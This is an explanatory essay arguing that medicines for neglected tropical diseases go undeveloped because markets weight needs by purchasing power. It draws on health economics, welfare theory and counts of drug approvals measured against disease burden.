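# Neglected diseases as evidence that markets serve purchasing power rather than people

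## What neglected diseases are and how new medicines are paid for

A neglected disease is one that occurs mainly among poor populations and for which the expected sales of a medicine would not cover a company's research costs. Most of these diseases are infections of the rural tropics and are rare in rich countries.

Sleeping sickness, or human African trypanosomiasis, is the usual example. Tsetse flies carry the parasite, and the people they bite are mostly farmers, fishers, herders and hunters in rural sub-Saharan Africa. Without treatment the disease is generally fatal, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Trypanosomiasis, human African (sleeping sickness)* (2023). For decades the most widely available treatment was melarsoprol, a highly toxic derivative of arsenic. It killed one patient in twenty, according to *Sleeping sickness* (2025) from the Drugs for Neglected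 Diseases initiative (DNDi), a non-profit developer of medicines. Doctors from Médecins Sans Frontières, a founding partner of DNDi, were still treating outbreaks with melarsoprol in the 1990s because they had nothing else to give.

River blindness (onchocerciasis) is caused by a parasitic worm spread by blackflies, which breed in fast-flowing rivers. According to WHO's *Onchocerciasis* (2025), it causes severe itching, disfigured skin and sometimes permanent blindness, mostly among rural people in sub-Saharan Africa and Yemen, with smaller pockets in Latin America. Visceral leishmaniasis, a deadlier parasitic disease spread by sandflies, attacks the spleen, liver and bone marrow and kills most untreated patients. Daniel Ngamije Madandi, who directs WHO's work on malaria and neglected tropical diseases, called the older drugs for it "nearly as punishing as the disease itself" in a statement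 that the health-information forum HIFA reposted as *WHO updates treatment guidelines on visceral and post-kala-azar dermal leishmaniasis*.

### Two lists, and the scale of the problem

WHO keeps a formal list of "neglected tropical diseases", which differs from the set that most writers on drug research have in mind. The list in WHO's *Neglected tropical diseases* has 21 entries, several of them groups of related conditions. It includes Buruli ulcer, yaws, leprosy, rabies, dengue, Chagas disease and snakebite, but not malaria, tuberculosis or HIV, although all three fall heavily on the poor. According to WHO's *World NTD Day 2026* (2026), the listed diseases are called neglected because they ranked very low on the global health agenda and drew little attention or funding, whereas those three did draw attention. Boutayeb (2007), in *Developing countries and neglected diseases*, complained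 that the Millennium Development Goals, the United Nations targets of the time, concentrated on HIV, malaria and tuberculosis and grouped all others as "other disease".

People who study research spending use a commercial test instead. *Poverty-related and neglected diseases* (von Philipsborn, Steinbeis and colleagues, 2015) takes its data from G-FINDER, a survey of research funding that includes a disease if it meets three conditions: it falls disproportionately on people in developing countries, it needs new products, and its market is too small to attract industry. Malaria and tuberculosis meet all three. Since this test matches the definition above, "neglected disease" from here on means any disease that passes it, and "neglected tropical disease" means one on WHO's list.

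WHO's 2026 global report on neglected tropical diseases puts the number of people who needed an intervention in 2024 at 1.41 billion, according to the press release that allAfrica (2026) carried. This figure includes many people who are not ill, because an intervention may be preventive. Where a worm infection is common, for example, health workers often give a dose to the whole community. WHO's estimate of the number of people these diseases actually affect is somewhat lower, at more than a billion. The diseases cause about 120,000 deaths and 14.1 million disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) each year. DALYs add the years people lose to early death to the years they live in poor health, weighted by severity. Deaths are few relative to the number of people affected because much of the harm is blindness, swollen limbs, scarring and lost work.

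The same report contains much good news. The 1.41 billion is 36 percent below the figure for 2010 and 19 percent below that for 2020. By June 2026, 63 countries had eliminated at least one neglected tropical disease, up from 42 at the end of 2020. Reported cases of sleeping sickness have fallen by 98 percent since 1999, and Guinea worm disease, a painful infection from contaminated drinking water, was down to ten human cases in 2025. No medicine cures Guinea worm; health workers reduced its spread with water filters and by tracking each case. But dengue reached a record 15.1 million cases in 2024, deaths from the insect-borne diseases have risen, and cuts in donor money have disrupted some programmes.

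The 1.41 billion figure includes many people whose diseases already have medicines. WHO counts 12 manufacturers that donate 19 kinds of medicine, and more than 880 million people received treatment in 2024. For many diseases on the list, the difficulty is getting existing drugs to patients; rabies has had a vaccine since the nineteenth century. For others, the drugs are old or poor. Chagas disease, which can damage the heart and gut, affects an estimated six million people, mostly in Latin America. Sullivan (2025), in *Rethinking pharmaceutical development*, notes that its two drugs were first registered in 1965 and 1971, require 30 to 60 days of tablets, and work less well once the infection is chronic. Shortfalls like these are relevant to how markets direct research, and the 1.41 billion figure is a poor measure of them.

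### How a medicine pays for its own research

Manufacturers can give pills away by the billion because most pills cost little to make once somebody has found the compound and proved that it works. The finding and proving are what cost money. Researchers look for a promising compound, test it in cells and animals, and then run trials in growing numbers of people before a regulator decides whether to approve it. Most candidates fail along the way. Sullivan puts the chance of eventual approval below 1 percent for a product still in preclinical research and below 10 percent for one that has entered human trials. He also cites an estimate by Joseph DiMasi, an economist who studies drug development, of $2.56 billion per approved drug. That sum includes the money spent on failures and the return that investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited, so it is much larger than the bill for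 any one drug's trials, and estimates of this kind vary a good deal with the method. (Sullivan works for a non-profit drug developer and argues for more non-profit development; a high figure for research costs doesn't hurt his case.)

Economists call research of this kind a fixed cost because a company pays for it once, before selling the first unit, and the amount is the same whether the drug treats a thousand people or a hundred million. A rival that copies the finished drug has to cover only the cost of production, so it can charge slightly more than that and push the price too low for the original developer to recover its research spending. A company that expected this would not begin the research.

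Patents are the usual answer. A patent is a temporary exclusive right to sell an invention, and while it lasts the holder can charge more than the drug costs to make. The surplus on each sale goes toward the fixed cost. In rough terms the research pays if

number of buyers × (price − production cost per buyer) ≥ fixed cost.

If a company has to recover DiMasi's $2.56 billion from a million buyers over the life of the patent, each must contribute $2,560 on top of the cost of production. With a hundred million buyers, the contribution falls to about $26. A company can therefore recover its outlay from a few people who pay a lot or from many who pay a little, but it runs into difficulty when patients can't afford even a little. Sullivan reports 2024 sales of around $25 billion for pembrolizumab, a cancer drug, and $21.6 billion for medicines based on semaglutide, which treat diabetes and obesity.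 Sales aren't profit, but one year's revenue from either is more than eight times the $2.56 billion.

Few patients pay such sums themselves. In rich countries, insurers and governments pay most of the bill for expensive medicines with money pooled from people who are mostly well. *One step forward, one step sideways?*, an article on research capacity for neglected diseases, describes the typical market as large numbers of chronically ill people in rich countries who can afford their medicines or, more often, have public cover. So the money that counts when a company decides what to develop is the combined amount that patients and their insurers or governments can pay. In poor countries, both sources of money are scarce. Boutayeb cites public spending on drugs of under $6 in sub-Saharan Africa against around $240 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. These figures are more than twenty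 years old and are included only to show the size of the gap.

Broader figures for health spending from the same period are consistent with this. The WHO's Commission on Macroeconomics and Health, chaired by the economist Jeffrey Sachs, reported that total health spending in 1997 was $11 per person in the least-developed countries and about $1,900 in high-income countries (Sachs, 2001). It added that private health spending in poor countries tends to come out of pocket when patients fall ill, with very little insurance. A Congolese farmer with sleeping sickness in 1997 therefore had, in effect, only the household's cash and a small share of a government budget that also had to pay for everything else.

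Sachs's report also explains why patents do not help such a patient. In rich countries, public money pays for basic science, which firms have little reason to fund because they could not keep the results to themselves, and patents then reward the companies that turn the science into products. In the United States, for instance, the federally funded National Institutes of Health supply much of the science on which drug companies build. For diseases specific to poor countries, both forms of support fail. The governments there cannot afford to subsidise research, and a patent on a drug that nobody can buy is worth almost nothing.

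Drug companies have said as much themselves. *One step forward, one step sideways?* quotes Daniel Vasella, then chief executive of the Swiss company Novartis, telling the *Financial Times*, "You can't expect for-profit organization[s] to do this on a large scale." People in global health usually call the situation a market failure, and *Funding global health product R&D* applies the phrase to patients' lack of purchasing power, meaning how much they can buy. The term is slightly odd here because a market in which companies develop only what paying customers want is working in the ordinary way, and the complaint is about who has the money.

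### Three types of disease

Poor patients sometimes benefit from commercial research, depending largely on who else has the disease. Sachs's report sorted diseases into three types on this basis, and researchers still use the scheme. WHO's *Defining disease types I, II and III* (2012) tried to make it precise by dividing, for each disease, the DALYs lost per 100,000 people in low- and middle-income countries by the DALYs lost per 100,000 in high-income countries, using data for 2004. A ratio of 1 means that the disease causes the same loss per person in both groups.

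| Type | Where the disease occurs (Sachs) | Ratio (WHO) | Examples, with WHO's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Rich and poor countries, with many people at risk in each | below 3 | Diabetes (0.8), ischaemic heart disease (1.2) |
| II | Both, but with a substantial proportion of cases in poor countries | 3 to 35 | HIV/AIDS (17), tuberculosis (32) |
| III | Overwhelmingly or only in developing countries | above 35 | Leishmaniasis (123), river blindness (152), malaria (185), sleeping sickness (867) |

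Rich buyers already give companies a reason to research Type I diseases, and the problem for poor countries is the price of the resulting products. According to Sachs's report, many vaccines of the previous twenty years had not spread widely in poor countries because of their cost. Type II diseases get some research because they also have patients in rich countries, but less than their burden warrants, and the research may not suit conditions in poor countries. Type III diseases get essentially no commercial research, and treatments for them are often found by luck. Ivermectin, now the standard drug for river blindness, was a veterinary medicine made by the American company Merck before it proved effective against the worm in humans.

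WHO's staff chose the numerical cut-offs by looking for groups that matched what the Commission seemed to mean, and said the boundaries were only a suggestion. Malaria falls in Type III on their figures, while Sachs placed it between II and III. Measles, one of Sachs's own examples of Type I, has a ratio of 267, well inside Type III. Rich countries vaccinate nearly all their children against it, so their burden has almost vanished, and what remains falls on children who do not get the existing vaccine. The ratio shows where people suffer from a disease now, not whether anyone had a commercial reason to work on it. A single disease can also fit more than one type. HIV in adults has drugs because rich countries wanted them, but the same 2012 WHO paper found very little work on versions for infants and children, most of whom live in low-income countries, and concluded that HIV looked like a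 Type III disease in this respect.

The thesis is that markets for medicines weigh each need by the money behind it, so research goes where sales can repay its fixed cost rather than to the diseases of people who cannot pay, however many they are and however ill. Neglected diseases are the evidence for this. Attempts to correct the pattern, by paying for research directly or promising a reward for the result, show what it takes to put money behind a need that has none. Later sections test the thesis against the record and then consider what it implies for people whose share of the world's wealth falls, a group that could come to include most people if AI systems take over production.

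## Need, demand and the rule by which markets choose

Research is profitable only if sales revenue, after production costs, covers the fixed cost. A patient's health affects this calculation only through what somebody will pay. How far health needs and payment can diverge depends on the difference between needing a medicine, being willing to pay for it and adding to the demand that a company can sell to.

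### Need, willingness to pay and effective demand

A person's need for a medicine is how much it would improve their health or life, regardless of what they can pay. Their willingness to pay is the most they would pay for it, which depends on their need, how much money they have and what else they must buy. A patient adds to effective demand only if they, or someone paying for them, will pay the seller's price.

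Suppose a tourist and a farmer catch sleeping sickness in the same district. Both will probably die without treatment, so their needs are about equal. The tourist's insurer would pay $10,000 for a cure, while the farmer's household could raise $40 by selling its goats. If a course of treatment costs $100, the tourist adds to effective demand and the farmer does not.

Demand can also exceed need. A drug for baldness may have large effective demand but meet very little need. People with money may also not buy a drug they badly need, because an early infection has no symptoms or no nearby clinic stocks the drug. Kremer (2002), in *Pharmaceuticals and the Developing World*, notes that many people in developing countries do not get even inexpensive medicines, so a low price alone doesn't turn need into demand.

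### Why richer people pay more for the same health gain

Willingness to pay rises with income even when need stays the same, because an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. Economists call the benefit a person gets from one more dollar the marginal utility of money, and they usually assume that it falls as a person's consumption rises. For a treatment that lowers the risk of dying by a small amount Δp, the most a person will pay is roughly

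willingness to pay ≈ Δp × V ÷ u′(c)

where V is how much better off the person is alive than dead, and u′(c) is the marginal utility of money at consumption level c. Two people can have the same Δp and the same V, and therefore the same need, and the richer one will still pay more because u′(c) is smaller.

*Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change* (Bressler and Heal, 2022) reports that a standard estimate of the elasticity is about 1, meaning that a person with 1 percent more income will pay about 1 percent more to avoid the same risk, though the empirical estimates remain uncertain. On that estimate, if someone living on $50,000 a year would pay up to $500 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, someone living on $1,000 would pay up to $10. The $10 is as large a sacrifice for the poorer person as the $500 is for the richer one. Under standard assumptions, the paper shows, the two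 people value their lives equally in terms of welfare, even though the richer person's valuation in dollars is fifty times as high.

Governments have fought over whether to value lives by people's ability to pay. In 1995 a draft chapter for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, valued an early death in a developed country at ten times one in a developing country. India's environment minister called the approach "absurd and discriminatory", and governments implicitly rejected it in the summary they negotiated. Agencies in the United States and Britain avoid the problem at home by giving every death the same average value, regardless of what the person could have paid.

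Willingness to pay is a fair guide to what people should buy with their own money, but a poor guide to which of two people should get a medicine. Bressler and Heal find compelling reasons for valuing risks by individual willingness to pay where the people who benefit from a policy also bear its cost. A rule that made villagers on $1,000 a year spend $500 on a vaccine they value at $10 would take half their income, and they would rightly object. Bar-Gill writes in *Willingness to Pay* that, for anyone who cares about welfare, the measure matters only as a stand-in for people's preferences, and that critics think differences in wealth make it a bad one.

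### A worked example

Suppose that research on a medicine costs $1 billion whatever the disease, that a patent protects its sales for ten years, and that each course of treatment gives a patient one extra year of healthy life. Suppose also that there is no discounting, so money later counts as much as money today.

| Disease | Patients a year | Each pays above production cost | Total over ten years | Left after research |
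|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 million | $5 | $500 million | −$500 million |
| B | 20,000 | $20,000 | $4 billion | $3 billion |
| C | 1 million | $150 | $1.5 billion | $500 million |

A company that depends on sales will develop the drug for B, not the drug for A. Over the ten years, the drug for A would give patients 100 million healthy years, 500 times the 200,000 from the drug for B. But $20,000 is 4,000 times $5, so each B patient counts as much as 4,000 A patients in the company's calculations.

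A fifty-fold gap in income would explain only a small part of that 4,000. Insurance could explain much of the rest. If a billion insured people share disease B's yearly bill of $400 million, each pays 40 cents a year. Disease A's patients have no such pool.

Near the break-even point, a small change in revenue or cost can determine whether research is profitable. If each A patient could pay $10 instead of $5, the ten-year total would reach $1 billion and the research would just break even. At $5 per patient, it would be profitable if scientists could do it for less than $500 million.

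### Threshold tests and ranking tests

A drug for disease C has expected sales of $1.5 billion, which exceed the cost of research, so it passes the threshold test of covering its cost. If every project that passes this test goes ahead, C's patients get their drug even though B's patients are richer.

Now suppose there are enough chemists, laboratories and trial sites for only one project. The company then has to rank the projects by profit. B leaves $3 billion after research costs and C leaves $500 million, so the company chooses B. C's patients have as much money behind them as before, and their drug would still be profitable, but they go without it because B's patients have more.

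It is unclear how often ranking applies, because capacity can in principle grow. If one company turns down C, another could borrow the money, hire scientists and earn the $500 million. But skilled people take years to train, and companies compete for them in the meantime. If companies with more lucrative projects bid up salaries and trial costs until research on C costs $1.6 billion, C fails the threshold test as well. Competition for scarce inputs can therefore exclude less profitable projects even if no company ranks them.

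Joel Waldfogel, an economist then at the Wharton business school, described something close to this difference in consumer markets. In *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007), he argued that people with uncommon tastes go unserved when fixed costs are high and tastes differ between groups. In his data on American radio, which Knowledge at Wharton summarises, black and white listeners mostly chose different stations. A larger share of black people listened in cities with larger black populations, but larger white populations did not increase black listening. A typical city has several stations, so the choice available to each group depends mainly on the group's own size, much as it would under a threshold test.

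Daily newspapers worked differently, because a typical American city had only one major paper. Where the white population was larger, the paper leaned toward white readers' tastes and black residents were less likely to subscribe. With only one paper, serving one group better meant serving the other worse, as happens to C when there is room for only one project.

Some reviewers thought Waldfogel had made too much of a familiar point. A reviewer for the Independent Institute, an American research organisation that favours free markets, accepted that goods with few buyers may never reach the shops but called "tyranny" an overstatement. The economics blog Marginal Revolution praised his account of fixed costs but was less pessimistic about markets, citing satellite radio as a way to serve thinly populated areas. Waldfogel acknowledged that wider trade and cheaper ways to customise products help.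 In the example, the equivalents would be more paying patients for A or cheaper research.

Neglected diseases differ from Waldfogel's cases because A's patients have too little money, whereas his minorities are too few. The sales condition multiplies group size by purchasing power per person, so a group can fail it for either reason, and B's patients pass it despite being the smallest group in the table.

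### Selection without intention

None of this requires greedy managers. Suppose two companies start with $1 billion each. One company's managers develop a drug for disease A out of sympathy for its patients, and after ten years the company has $500 million left. The other's managers develop a drug for disease B because they find it scientifically interesting, never look at the accounts, and end with $4 billion. The first company can't afford another project of the same size, while the second can afford four. Over time, the industry would fill with people who know about diseases like B, and it would be hard to tell from their motives how that had happened.

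"Selection" here means that firms, products and lines of research that bring in revenue survive and expand while the others shrink, whatever anyone intends. A large company can fund unprofitable work for years from profits made elsewhere, as drug makers that donate medicines do, and non-profit developers survive on grants. But that work also lasts only as long as somebody pays for it.

Drug companies' retreat from research on infections may be an example. In a 2025 article, Michelle Childs of DNDi named Johnson & Johnson, Bristol Myers Squibb, AbbVie, Sanofi, AstraZeneca and Allergan among the companies that had partly or completely stopped it. She wrote that over two decades large companies had shifted to cancer, obesity and autoimmune diseases, because medicines for infections are costly and uncertain to develop and earn less. That fits a ranking test, since returns were lower than elsewhere,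 and also a threshold test if some projects would have lost money. Childs doesn't distinguish between the two. New antibiotics earn little even in rich countries, because patients take them for a short time and doctors hold the best ones in reserve, so poverty isn't the whole explanation.

### Unequal money or a market failure?

Childs called the neglect of infections "a textbook market failure". Barder, Kremer and Williams had already disagreed on one point in *Advance Market Commitments* (2006). They gave the poverty of patients and their governments as one reason companies do little research on vaccines for these diseases, but wrote that "in a technical sense, this is not a market failure." The disagreement is partly about terminology, but the term also covers two different claims.

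One interpretation is that the market works as designed and the problem is how money is distributed. Patients with disease A value the medicine at $500 million in total, because that is all they can spare, and it costs $1 billion to develop. Leaving it undeveloped is therefore correct by economists' standard of efficiency.

The other claim is that the market fails even by its own standard, because buyers would have paid enough to cover the cost and still got nothing. Barder and colleagues identify two ways in which this happens. (Kremer had set out the case for paying companies to fill the gap in *Strong Medicine*, a 2004 book with the economist Rachel Glennerster.)

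One obstacle is the buyer's incentive to cut the price after the research is done. Suppose the governments of A's countries would pay up to $15 per patient above production cost, or $1.5 billion over ten years. Before the research begins, they would be willing to promise $12, which is enough to cover its cost. Once the drug exists, the company has spent its $1 billion and can't get it back, so it gains from any sale above production cost, even at a margin of $1. A health minister with a small budget will then push for the lowest price, since a lower price treats more people. The company foresees this and never starts the research. Economists call such a promise time-inconsistent, because the person who makes it will later have a reason to break it. Barder and colleagues thought the problem was severe for vaccines, which governments mostly buy, and which poor countries buy through a few large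 agencies such as UNICEF.

Spillovers can also leave research unfunded. Suppose fifty governments each value a drug for disease A at $30 million. Together they would pay $1.5 billion, but none would pay for the research alone, and each does better if the others pay and it benefits for free. Patents reduce this problem by keeping the price above production cost, so that every user contributes to the research, but the higher price shuts out patients who could have afforded the pill at cost.

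A company that can charge only one price faces a similar problem. Suppose that one million of A's 10 million yearly patients would pay $48 above production cost, another million would pay $24, and the rest would pay $5. No single price would bring in more than $50 million a year above production cost, although the drug is worth $112 million a year to patients. Over ten years, its value would exceed the $1 billion cost, but its sales would bring in at most $500 million.

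These failures need different remedies from poverty. A binding promise on price would solve the first and an agreement to share costs would solve the second, without anyone giving money to A's patients. But if those patients and their governments really can't pay more than $5 per patient, these remedies would still raise at most $500 million, and the drug for A would stay undeveloped.

Barder and colleagues proposed that donors promise, before a vaccine exists, to top up its price. In their example, a poor country or a donor on its behalf pays $1 per person for 200 million people, and sponsors raise the price to $15. Making the promise binding addresses the temptation to cut prices later. But the $1 payments would total only $200 million, while the sponsors would pay $2.8 billion. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that much of the problem is a lack of money, and that the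 plan would do more than repair a faulty market because sponsors would supply most of the purchasing power.

Another reason to think distribution explains more than these failures do is that the failures also occur in rich countries. Governments there bargain over prices and benefit from one another's research, yet companies still develop drugs for diabetes and cancer. The failures may well be worse in poor countries, with many small governments and a few large buyers, but they can't easily explain why medicines for sleeping sickness lagged so far behind. Childs's label fits best where she mentions the risk of pandemics, because a drug that stops an outbreak protects people who never buy it, which is a spillover in the strict sense.

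### What the first welfare theorem promises

Defenders of markets often appeal to the first welfare theorem. The theorem assumes that every good has a market, that no buyer or seller is large enough to influence prices, that no one's trade affects outsiders, and that people know what they are buying. Under these conditions, the outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

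The first welfare theorem shows only that competitive markets are Pareto efficient under certain conditions, meaning nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. If a man has no money and the medicine he needs is in a rich woman's cupboard, leaving it there is Pareto efficient as long as she would rather keep it. The theorem holds for any starting distribution of money, however bad, and doesn't imply that needs are met or that total welfare is as large as it could be. Under further conditions, the second welfare theorem shows that a society can reach any efficient outcome it prefers by redistributing money first and then leaving trade alone. This is the standard reason economists give for treating efficiency and fairness separately, and it assumes that somebody does the redistributing.

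The theorem doesn't apply to medicines as it stands, because it assumes that no seller can set its own price, and patents fund drug research by letting companies do so. Waldfogel argued more generally that the expectation that a perfect market does everything worth doing "does not carry over" to markets with high fixed costs.

The economist Takashi Negishi made the role of money explicit in 1960. He proved that one can find the outcome of a competitive market by maximising a weighted sum of everyone's welfare,

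α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … , with each weight α = 1 ÷ u′(c),

so that each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of money. *Yquilibrium* (2023) proves a matching result that starts from prices instead of quantities. Nobody chooses the weights. They are the ones a planner would have to use to arrive at what the market produces anyway. If utility is logarithmic, a common assumption, u′(c) is 1 ÷ c and the weight is simply c, so a person who consumes $50,000 a year counts for fifty times as much as one who consumes $1,000. The formula for willingness to pay has the same factor in it. It multiplies the health gain, Δp × V, by the person's Negishi weight.

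Several leading models in climate economics use these weights. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, explains that they make a market outcome convenient to compute and keep large transfers between regions out of the model's optimal policy. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, notes that without them the optimal policy in these models would equalise income across the world. Lang says that, under certain assumptions, a model with these weights behaves like "one dollar, one vote", while one that counts everybody equally behaves roughly like "one person, one vote". In his simulations, equal weights raise the best worldwide carbon price by about 15 percent, mainly because Africa suffers the most from warming and would prefer a price more than twice the one that suits the United States.

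Fifteen percent is a modest effect for such a large change in weights, because rich and poor regions both want less warming and disagree only about how much. The weights matter far more when two groups want different things, as with a drug for sleeping sickness, which few people in rich countries want.

Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014), in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, estimated such weights for American radio, a market with fixed costs. They caution that a minority that gets fewer stations is not necessarily suffering from bias. Even a planner who cared equally about everyone would give a small group fewer stations, because each station's cost would be spread over fewer listeners. So they estimated how much people listen and what stations cost, and worked out which weights would make the existing set of stations the best one. They found that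 white listeners counted two to three times as much as black listeners, and non-Hispanic listeners one and a half to two times as much as Hispanic listeners.

The same check gives a clearer result in the worked example, because A has more patients than B. A planner who counted everyone equally would choose A. To prefer B for the patients' sake, the planner would have to value one healthy year for a B patient above 500 healthy years for A patients.

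### Posner, Dworkin and whether wealth is a value

One could reply that money is the right measure. Richard Posner, an American legal scholar who later became a federal judge, came close to saying so in *Utilitarianism, Economics, and Legal Theory* (1979). He proposed that law should maximise wealth, meaning the total value of things measured by what people will pay for them or, if they already own them, what they would accept to part with them. He distinguished this from utilitarianism, which seeks to maximise happiness. Under Posner's rule, a person with a great capacity for pleasure but no money has no special claim, whereas people usually get money by producing something that others want.

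In his textbook *Economic Analysis of Law*, Richard Posner imagined a scarce growth hormone that could save a poor family's child from dwarfism or make a rich family's child, already of normal height, a few inches taller. If the rich family bids more, the hormone is more valuable in its hands by Posner's definition, even though it would bring the poor family more happiness.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacked the proposal in *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980). In his example, Derek is poor and sick, and owns a book that is one of his few comforts. He would sell it for $2, but only because he needs medicine. Amartya, who is rich and contented, would pay $3 for it on the slim chance that he might read it one day. If a tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without paying Derek, society is $1 wealthier by Posner's measure. Dworkin saw no respect in which it was better.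 He argued that wealth might be useful as a means to other things, but that an increase in it has no worth of its own to set against Derek's loss.

Posner replied in *The Value of Wealth* (1980). His strongest argument rests on the link between money and production, since a rule that rewards people for making what others want tends to leave most of them better off in the long run. But the link is loose, because a child born in rural Congo has no money for reasons unrelated to what she has produced, and a rich child's parents paid for the hormone. Posner later retreated to a more pragmatic position, treating wealth as one useful tool for judges and leaving questions of distribution largely to legislatures. This can work within a rich country, where a legislature can tax some people to buy medicines for others. Bressler and Heal point out that no tax authority exists above nations, so a family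 with sleeping sickness has to rely on its own government, which is also poor, or on the generosity of foreigners.

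## How far research departs from the burden of disease

If companies choose their research by expected sales, new medicines for the diseases of poor people should be scarce compared with the harm those diseases do. Researchers have tested this by counting approved drugs, clinical trials and money spent. Their results depend a good deal on which diseases they treat as neglected and which denominator they use.

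### Counting new medicines

In 2002, Patrice Trouiller and colleagues published the best-known count of new drugs for neglected diseases. Between 1975 and 1999, 1,393 new chemical entities, meaning drugs whose active molecule no regulator had approved before, reached the market. Sixteen of them, or 1.1 percent, were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis. The team counted 26 HIV drugs separately. Counting HIV as neglected would raise the total to 42, but patients in rich countries were the main market for most HIV drugs.

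Cohen, Dibner and Wilson (2010), in *Development of and Access to Products for Neglected Diseases*, repeated Trouiller's count with the same definition of "neglected" and found 32 drugs instead of 16. They searched commercial drug databases and the websites of regulators from the United States to Kenya, and concluded that five of the original 16 had not won approval in the period, while the list had missed many that had. Tuberculosis drugs rose from 3 to 12. Some of the increase may come from fixed-dose combinations, pills that contain two or more drugs, which Cohen and colleagues included. They then switched to the definition G-FINDER uses, which added HIV medicines for children, bacterial pneumonia and meningitis, and some diarrhoeal diseases, among others, and brought the total to 46.

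They did not recount the total of 1,393 drugs. If that total is right, 32 drugs make up 2.3 percent of it, double Trouiller's share but still very low.

The same paper covers January 2000 to May 2009, when donors were spending far more. It lists 26 new products, about 2.8 a year, up from 1.8 in the earlier period. But ten of the 26 were HIV drugs that gained approval for use in children, and eleven were for malaria. For all other neglected diseases combined, the rate fell from about 1.3 a year to 0.5, and no new tuberculosis drug appeared. Cohen and colleagues warned that many projects begun after 2000 had not had time to finish. In July 2009 they found 97 products in clinical development, three-quarters of them vaccines.

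In a 2013 study, Belen Pedrique and colleagues, several of whom worked for DNDi, looked at everything regulators approved from 2000 to 2011. They counted malaria, tuberculosis, diarrhoeal diseases and a range of tropical infections as neglected. Malan, Lasseur and colleagues (2024), in *Disease foci of pharmaceutical research and development*, report the study's result as 37 of 850 new products. Twenty-five of the 37 were old drugs with a new use or formulation, eight were vaccines, and four were new chemical entities. Regulators approved 336 new chemical entities for all diseases in those years, so neglected diseases accounted for 4.4 percent of new products and 1.2 percent of new chemical entities.

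A count of new chemical entities better shows how often somebody was willing to pay for research from an early stage, but it leaves out new formulations of existing drugs, which can help patients just as much. Novartis's Coartem Baby is the first malaria treatment for newborns and young infants, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss non-profit drugmakers team up as funding shrinks*. It is a new formulation of two drugs that doctors already gave to older children.

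The most recent count is also the least reliable. Sullivan reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved 13 new medicines for neglected tropical diseases, malaria and tuberculosis since 2008, against more than 1,000 for other conditions. Devpolicy Blog's *A not-for-profit medicine development model to address global health inequities* (2026) repeats both numbers a year later. Sullivan took the 13 from a review published in 2023, so it probably misses the latest approvals. The 1,000 looks too high, because the FDA's annual lists of novel drugs average about 40 a year over the period. That gives a total nearer 700, of which 13 is about 2 percent. A US count also leaves out products that developers register only elsewhere, such as a malaria combination that Kenya approved in 2005.

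| Count | Period | Diseases treated as neglected | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trouiller | 1975–1999 | Tropical diseases, tuberculosis | 16 of 1,393 new chemical entities | 1.1% |
| Cohen and colleagues, recount | 1975–1999 | The same | 32, against the same 1,393 | 2.3% |
| Pedrique, all products | 2000–2011 | Malaria, tuberculosis, diarrhoeal and tropical diseases | 37 of 850 products | 4.4% |
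| Pedrique, new molecules | 2000–2011 | The same | 4 of 336 new chemical entities | 1.2% |
| Sullivan | Since 2008 | Neglected tropical diseases, malaria, tuberculosis | 13 US approvals, against 700 to 1,000 | 1–2% |

### Comparing the counts with the burden

A 2 percent share would be reasonable if these diseases caused 2 percent of the world's ill health. Researchers usually measure ill health in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which count the years people lose to early death and poor health.

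Malan and colleagues put neglected diseases at 10.5 percent of the world's DALYs, with malaria and tuberculosis at 2.2 percent each. (They give the world total as about 1.5 million DALYs, which must mean 1.5 billion, since the tropical diseases on WHO's list alone account for 14 million a year.) Their burden estimate seems to be WHO's for 2004, and today's share is probably smaller. According to a WHO summary reproduced by Human Progress (2025), the burden of the listed tropical diseases fell by 18 percent between 2015 and 2021.

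Even so, the gap is wide. In the period Pedrique studied, neglected diseases accounted for about 10% of the disease burden, but only about 4% of new products and less than 1.25% of new molecules.

Clinical trials show much the same pattern. Pedrique and colleagues searched trial registers and found that 2,016 of the 148,445 trials on record at the end of 2011, or 1.4 percent, concerned neglected diseases. A team led by John-Arne Røttingen, a Norwegian physician, reported in the *Lancet* that trials covered diseases relevant to high-income countries seven to eight times as often as diseases whose burden lies mainly in poorer ones. Counting registered trials is a rough measure, because a trial with forty patients counts as much as one with forty thousand. But a project usually reaches trials years before it reaches a regulator, so the low number of approvals wasn't just due to research still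 being under way.

Malan and colleagues at WHO used a different early signal, the generic names that WHO gives to drug substances. A company needs one before it can apply to register a new drug, and usually asks for it during the first or second phase of human trials. They sorted the names proposed between 1953 and 2022 by type of drug. In the first decade, drugs against infections and parasites made up 23.5 percent of the names. In the last decade, cancer drugs and drugs that act on the immune system made up 56.3 percent, while drugs for infections, heart disease, pain and disorders of the nervous system together made up 23.5 percent. Of the 92 drugs against infections and parasites in their count of approvals for 2003 to 2022, 66 were antivirals. They found no new drug against worms after moxidectin, a treatment for river blindness named around 1990 and approved in the US in 2018.

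Malan and colleagues measured need by WHO's model list of essential medicines, the drugs a health system should always have in stock. About a third of approved drugs against infections and parasites are on the list, compared with a sixth of cancer drugs. This is weaker evidence than the DALY comparison because WHO considers cost when it chooses drugs for the list. That favours old, cheap drugs, and there are many of those for infections.

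### How much research would be enough?

Nobody has shown that each disease's share of research ought to match its share of the burden. Some diseases cause great harm even though good treatments exist, because patients have no clinic to provide them. Others have no promising scientific lead, so extra money would achieve little for now. A planner who cared equally about everyone would spend the next dollar where it would prevent the most harm, which might be on a disease with a modest burden and an easily solved research problem.

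Policy Cures, the group that then ran G-FINDER, admitted in *Neglected Disease Research and Development* (2024) that it still had no good measure of how much funding was enough. It preferred to assess the health gains from new products, and its early results suggested a return of more than a hundred dollars for each dollar of research. A few months later the estimate was more than 400 to 1, according to TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025). Reliable figures of this kind would be a better test than burden shares. But an estimate that quadruples within months depends heavily on its method, and these estimates come from organisations that want the funding to rise. They are also averages over a whole portfolio, and the next project could do much worse.

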